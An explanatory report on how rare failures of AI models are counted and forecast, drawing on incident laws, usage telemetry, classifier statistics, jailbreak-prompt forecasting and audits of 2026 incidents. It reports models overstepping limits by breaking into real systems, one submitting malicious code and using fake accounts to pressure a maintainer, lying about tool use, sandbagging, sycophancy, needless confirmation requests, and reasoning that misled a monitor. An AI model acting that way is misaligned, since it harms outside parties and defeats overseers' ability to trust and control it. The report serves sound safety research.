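| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of the systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
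| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The postponement comes from an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment delays the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and education. Once the reporting rules apply, companies will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

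The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. It leaves out near misses, so a failure mode that safeguards keep catching would not appear in records that use this definition.

California's law covers fewer events but does not always require harm. Developers must report when a model deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The other reportable events are deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law defines reportable events the same way. Such events should be rare enough that the reports will be more useful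 for investigating individual failures than for estimating trends.

Sidhu and colleagues compare what different incident reports cover. The European Commission's templates cover the software version and the likely cause, and a final report gives a more definite explanation. They also cover when the incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but they don't define the end, which could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. Reports under California's statute cover less: the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model in internal use.

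The comparison mentions no field for exposure, meaning the number of uses, in any of these frameworks. A proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would record how often a harm occurs, but regulators could not calculate a failure rate from the reports without the number of uses.

The most detailed records may never reach the databases that outside researchers use to study trends. According to Mengesha and colleagues, EU authorities have no duty to combine or publish the reports they receive, and the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure of individual incidents.

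## What developers' usage data can show

Developers can usually count how often people used a model without incident, which public databases don't record. When people use a model through a company's own website or app, the company can record every conversation, the exact version that replied, and labels from automatic classifiers that check for particular failures. Telemetry, the records a developer or operator collects automatically from a system in use, therefore lets a developer calculate failures per use for each version.

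Mengesha and colleagues found no public source with complete counts of conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI can use its own traffic to estimate how common sensitive conversations are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT and 0.07% of the people who use it in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message, so the two should not go on the same chart. Both rates measure exposures rather than failures. OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of failures, meaning replies that broke its guidelines, by 65% in challenging mental health conversations.

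### From a sample to a rate

Developers can't read millions of conversations, so they take a random sample, have an AI model label it, and compare some of the labels with human judgments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

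A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A stronger model rated these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The most common severe problem was reality distortion, for instance when Claude confirms a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

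The 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations, so random variation would move it by only about 6% in either direction. Labelling errors could matter much more. The researchers compared the stronger model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, using seven scales. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a separate check, the small model discarded 12% of the conversations that the full analysis rated as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

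Fifty conversations are too few to show whether the stronger model wrongly rates, say, one conversation in 2,000 as severe. That error rate alone would produce two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

Their study used Clio, an Anthropic tool that can also find patterns nobody thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*. An AI model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details. Clio groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category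 94% of the time. Failures are probably harder to sort than topics, because a wrong answer can look like a right one.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Anthropic (2026) reports that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

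### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain failure. A classifier catches 90% of these conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, we would expect:

| | With the failure | Without it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

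False alarms can also look like a persistent cause, as a small baseline error could in the toluene experiment. If the million conversations are one week's traffic and the developer then repairs the failure completely, weekly flags fall from 1,090 to 1,000 and stay there. An analyst who treated every flag as a real failure would conclude that over 90% of the problem remained. A repair that removed half of the failures would leave 1,045 flags. Since a count of this size typically varies by about 33, the analyst could not reliably tell a half repair from a complete one using one week's flags.

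An analyst who knows both of the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.10899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives the correct 0.01%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.105% of ordinary conversations and the analyst believes it flags 0.1%, the estimate is more than 50% too high.

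Human reviewers can estimate how many flags mark real failures by checking a sample. If they check 200 of the 1,090 flags and find 17 real failures, the total among the flags is probably between 60 and 140. Checking flags doesn't reveal the ten failures the classifier missed. To find those, reviewers would have to read unflagged conversations, of which only about one in 100,000 contains the failure. A second classifier could also filter the flags, but it would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first, and Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes.

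Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

### When no failures turn up

If a developer searches a large sample and finds no failures, that puts an upper limit on the failure rate, just as 1,000 hours without a failure does for software. A failure with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n independent exposures. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) starts from a known rate instead and calculates that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

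Ten million uses with no detected failures give an upper bound of three failures per ten million, which still allows 300 in the next billion. If the classifier catches only 90% of failures, the bound rises to about 333. It could be far higher if the uses are not independent. For example, if they were 100,000 automated requests that each ran 100 times with almost the same wording, they may provide little more evidence than 100,000 independent uses. The bound would then be about 30,000 failures in the next billion.

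Discovering a new kind of failure takes more than one example, because someone has to notice the pattern. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, includes an audit of about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 that found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. The 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of such a behaviour at 0.0004%, but the researchers claimed only to rule out new behaviours with a rate of about 0.003% or more. They assumed that the audit would always notice a behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. There is little evidence that the audit is that reliable, because they could check it against only one known discovery, which was a fairly common behaviour.

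These bounds apply only to the mix of uses in the sample. Suppose a model fails only when a particular subject comes up, as the model trained on poisonous fish recipes tended to do, and that this happens in one in a million conversations. Ten million conversations would then include about ten on that subject. Even if all ten went well, the model could still fail up to 26% of the time when the subject comes up. If the subject never came up in the sample, the data would set no limit on that failure rate.

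### A failure that users liked

OpenAI had plenty of usage data, but this did not stop it from releasing an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that, before the launch, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI decided to trust the positive user data and test results.

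The model presumably flattered users during that trial, but people often enjoy flattery, so it could raise the ratings that were supposed to reveal problems. The update had also introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the same kind of feedback helped shape the model and then counted as evidence that it was good. OpenAI thinks the new signal probably made the flattery worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

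Usage data helped after the launch. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its monitoring, which included user feedback, had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its account gives no figure for how often the flattery occurred.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations that Claude users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their values, which they often said they regretted. Ratings may therefore help developers find failures that users recognise, but users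 may give high ratings to conversations whose failures they don't notice.

### Rates predicted before release and measured after it

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the most detailed comparison of predicted and measured rates. It tests OpenAI's method, which replays recent conversations with a new model, on the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by replaying conversations people held with GPT-5.2. They then used the same automatic graders to measure the rates in real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. The table shows six of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

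| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions made by replaying conversations were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least that factor from one model to the next, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, did so in seven.

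For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. They were closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The researchers registered a first set of predictions before the release, then improved their method and registered the final set after the release but before looking at the measured rates. The first set did no better than assuming no change, and its advantage over the difficult prompts was small enough to be due to chance.

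Calculator hacking, the largest error, is also the clearest example in these data of a lasting failure mode. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. By GPT-5.2 it had dropped to 11 cases per 100,000 replies, and the replayed conversations suggested it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it tripled. Because OpenAI had recorded the model version and applied the same label throughout, it could see that the behaviour had persisted through two updates. The label doesn't show whether the same underlying flaw was responsible each time.

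To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The predicted and measured rates should then have matched, but some were still far apart, so the replay was causing errors. If it had reproduced real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a difference between the replay software and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected that difference.

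Test awareness seems to be a smaller problem. When asked whether conversations came from tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all conversations from standard tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

For a typical category, the measured rate varied more between weeks within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation within a deployment. A drop after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update fixed anything, unless the drop is unusually large.

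### What the logs leave out

Developers analyse only part of the use they could record. The OpenAI study covered only ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, business accounts, and use through other companies' software. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded business customers. A failure mode that appears mainly when companies run a model unattended could therefore be common but almost absent from these samples.

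Privacy protections can also hide rare failures. Clio removes small groups of conversations, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of such a group. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and would reach 50 only in a sample of about five million. A classifier built for that failure could count it in a smaller sample, but only if someone already knew to look for it.

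Companies also delete old conversations, which makes slow changes hard to study. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to look back over a year using conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer. The share of these with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the model had changed, how openly people talked to it had changed, or different people were leaving ratings.

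Better detection can raise a recorded rate, just as better reporting can raise an incident count. For a similar reason, OpenAI warns that its later figures for sensitive conversations may not be comparable with its earlier ones. Developers can avoid the problem by running the same classifier on old and new conversations, if they still have the old ones.

The developer of an openly released model may have no usage data for it. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers, and nothing requires them to send records back. They can also modify it, creating versions the developer has never seen.

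Outside researchers can still replay public conversations with these models. When OpenAI tried this with its own models and 100,000 WildChat conversations, the estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for misbehaviour associated with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for other kinds. They could calculate these errors only because OpenAI had records of real use to compare with the estimates. For most openly released models, nobody has complete records of use.

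## What controlled tests of AI models can uncover

Usage records contain only the failures that users happen to cause. A tester can instead choose the prompts, run each one hundreds of times and check every output, without guessing how many people used the model or how many reported a problem. In the waterborne model, counting labile and persistent pathogens separately gave information that no number of case reports could. Tests of AI models can similarly measure the failure probability directly, and they can provoke a failure mode that is latent in ordinary use. But testers have to find the right prompts, and the model has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere.

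### The risk of a single prompt

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt might lead to a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts once each and gets no harmful answers, the result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by running the prompt many times. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, calculating it from the model's probabilities for each successive word is quicker.

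If people send n prompts once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. More often, a few prompts with unusually high probabilities account for much of the risk. A small test will probably miss the worst prompts that a large number of users will send, so the tester has to forecast how likely those prompts are to cause a failure.

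### Forecasting from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern:

score of the worst prompt among n ≈ c + k ln n

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test, then extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for a 1-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth highest for a 1-in-100 prompt.

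For example, suppose the worst of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth worst has 0.01%. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

If the developer had run each of the 1,000 prompts only once, it would probably have seen no failures. It can now expect that someone among a million users will find a prompt that causes a failure about one time in twenty.

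To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous substances, and measured how Claude models responded. They made forecasts from small subsets of the prompts and compared them with the results from much larger subsets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

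They also compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast for the worst ones. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale they used.

| What they forecast | Error using the ten worst prompts | Error using all prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50-fold | 250-fold |
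| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 20-fold | 300-fold |

Although the average error was 50-fold, 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer who underestimates a risk may release a model that should have been held back.

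Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact sentence, which real users would rarely care about. In a smaller test, the researchers collected actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

### When the trigger is outside the sample

The forecast assumes that real prompts differ from the test prompts only in number. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, and they point out that attackers adapt their prompts to the model and users find new applications for it. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use. OpenAI's later method does this by replaying recent conversations, but it counts failures instead of extrapolating, so it can't forecast a failure too rare to appear in the replays. Developers could combine the two methods by measuring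 elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations.

Even that would not find every trigger. If one real prompt in a million mentions the sea, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including a prompt that does. For the model trained on poisonous fish recipes, the line would then almost certainly be based on ten prompts about other subjects, so the forecast would be the same whether the model failed on 1% of prompts about the sea or on all of them.

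A tester can also search for prompts that cause failures, for example with a program that keeps rewording a prompt to make a failure more likely. Jones and colleagues note that this can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if the program searches in the wrong place.

### Searching for planted flaws

Testers rarely know which flaws a model has, so their skill at finding flaws is hard to judge. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw and asking people to investigate the model without telling them what the flaw is.

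In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring systems that developers use to train AI, then asked four teams to find this hidden objective. Three teams had the model's internal parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but most outside researchers have only the access the fourth team had.

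Investigators did worse in a second exercise. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. One group trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and another group could not reliably identify those models. Training a suspect model on a single correct example restored hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had hidden nothing, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

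Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A flaw that researchers add through brief extra training could leave clearer traces than one that develops over months, but a flaw designed to evade detection could leave fewer traces.

### What a failed search proves

A test that finds no flaw is more convincing if it has detected that flaw in a model known to have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes such a check, using a simplified simulation of the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Eight of Anthropic's released models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs.

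So the simulation can expose a model with that tendency. A model that never attacked in the tests could still do so at a lower rate. By the 3/n rule, 50 runs without an attack would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The zero results also apply only to the situation that Anthropic simulated.

A model's behavior in a test can depend heavily on the starting situation. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), AISI found no model that began to sabotage research unprompted. But when testers placed models partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Anyone who saw only the first result might have concluded that none of the four models would take part in sabotage.

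Testers find some triggers by accident. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a security test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI treats its overall counts of cheating as minimums because the automatic monitor may miss some cases.

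Anthropic's audits before release missed a similar trigger, a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had never tested its models on such an exercise, so the audits did not reveal the behaviour behind the four incidents described below. It has since added such exercises to its standard tests and thinks other gaps probably remain.

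### Replaying real incidents

In the four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their task was to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model, across seven runs.

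Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the four incidents. It had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic then investigated three of the incidents by replaying them. Researchers returned a model to a chosen moment in the original run, changed something it had been told or shown, and let it continue. They repeated this many times for each change. The table gives the main results.

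| Model | What the researchers changed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the internet was real | It acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that a system was live on the public internet | It never continued with its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
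| Research model | Made a real company look fictional | It backed off in 0% of replays instead of 5.5% |
| Research model | Inserted the statement that the company was real into its reasoning | It backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, mostly by just reading information |

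A public database could file all of these incidents under the same heading, but the replays suggest different causes. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real and wrongly treated its own actions as permitted, so more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Mythos 5 kept going unless that evidence was unmistakable. Each change helped to separate causes that had produced the same outcome, as the drug that slows cell division did in HIV patients.

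When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model tends to continue a course of action partly because it has already started. A test that begins with a fresh conversation would miss this effect.

The replays also show that a single run can be misleading. In the original incident, the research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack, but it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that moment. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances are not independent, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

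These percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because each replay starts after a model has already gone some way toward causing harm. Other AI models judged the results, and Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in the absolute figures.

Anthropic also ran whole simulated exercises from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised all three figures. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside tests. If they arose in one task in a million, an 82% failure rate would produce 82 failures in every 100 million tasks.

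### The incident at the UK institute

AISI had its own incident in July 2026 while testing models with internet access deliberately switched on and some safeguards off. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes its technical report, which found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such cases in 43 runs of Mythos 5. Based on those 43 runs alone, the rate for that test could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

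In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the exercise, telling the model that its target was a real person who was not involved did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model directly, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

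This result is less encouraging than Anthropic's, because an explicit statement did change Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's replays. The two statements differed in content and were made in different exercises, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Both investigations found that the model's stated beliefs were a poor guide to what it would do.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were especially prominent in Mythos 5. They warn that invalid justifications could make misbehaviour harder to monitor. For example, one of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results,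 the monitor flagged about 50%. An incident count based on the first version would have missed nearly all the actions that the second flagged.

### When a model suspects a test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. In 96% of cases in an AISI test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting differently.

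Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Its researchers use tools that interpret a model's internal activity and count the cases in which awareness of a test seems to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, quotes Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2, which found such cases in 43% of the model's audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that the report gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

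That omission matters because a model that suspects a test might behave better or worse than usual. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that hide dangerous abilities or present themselves as safer than they are. But a model might also behave worse because nobody in a simulation can get hurt.

Suppose a model suspects a test in half of its test runs and causes harm in 10% of all runs. In ordinary use, it suspects a test only 5% of the time. The same measured rate could then mean two very different things:

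| | Model that behaves better when it suspects a test | Model that behaves worse when it suspects a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm when it suspects a test | 0% | 20% |
| Harm when it does not | 20% | 0% |
| Measured rate in the test | 10% | 10% |
| Rate in ordinary use | 19% | 1% |

Sorting the test runs by whether the model suspected it was being tested would distinguish these two, provided its suspicions were visible. But if a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 40 of every 1,000 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't. Even if none of those 40 went wrong, the failure rate in runs without suspicion could still be as high as 7%.

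Anthropic's simulated exercises fit the right-hand column less well than they first seem to. In every run in which Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it had said that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. But knowing that a situation is real probably doesn't ensure that the model is safe, because in the replays, evidence of reality changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. Its belief in a simulation may have been partly an excuse for carrying on. The belief also appeared outside tests, when Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation in the original incident. Anthropic suggests that models may lean toward this conclusion because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

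Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss harmful behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. Anthropic is also concerned by such behaviour, but points out that the model was correct when it said this in Anthropic's simulated exercises. If clumsy details revealed the simulation, harmful actions there are weaker evidence of how the model would act in real situations.

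Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the change. Anthropic has some evidence for training from comparing the final Mythos 5 with a version given extra training in respecting limits. The version with extra training was less prone to explaining away inconvenient evidence, with a median score of 2 instead of 4 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. But those scores also came from simulated tests, so they can't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

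Replaying real conversations largely prevents models from detecting a test, but a test is much harder to disguise when an agent works for hours and can inspect its surroundings. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal the test. Testers can't simply use real strangers to find out how a model treats them, as the incidents of 2026 showed.
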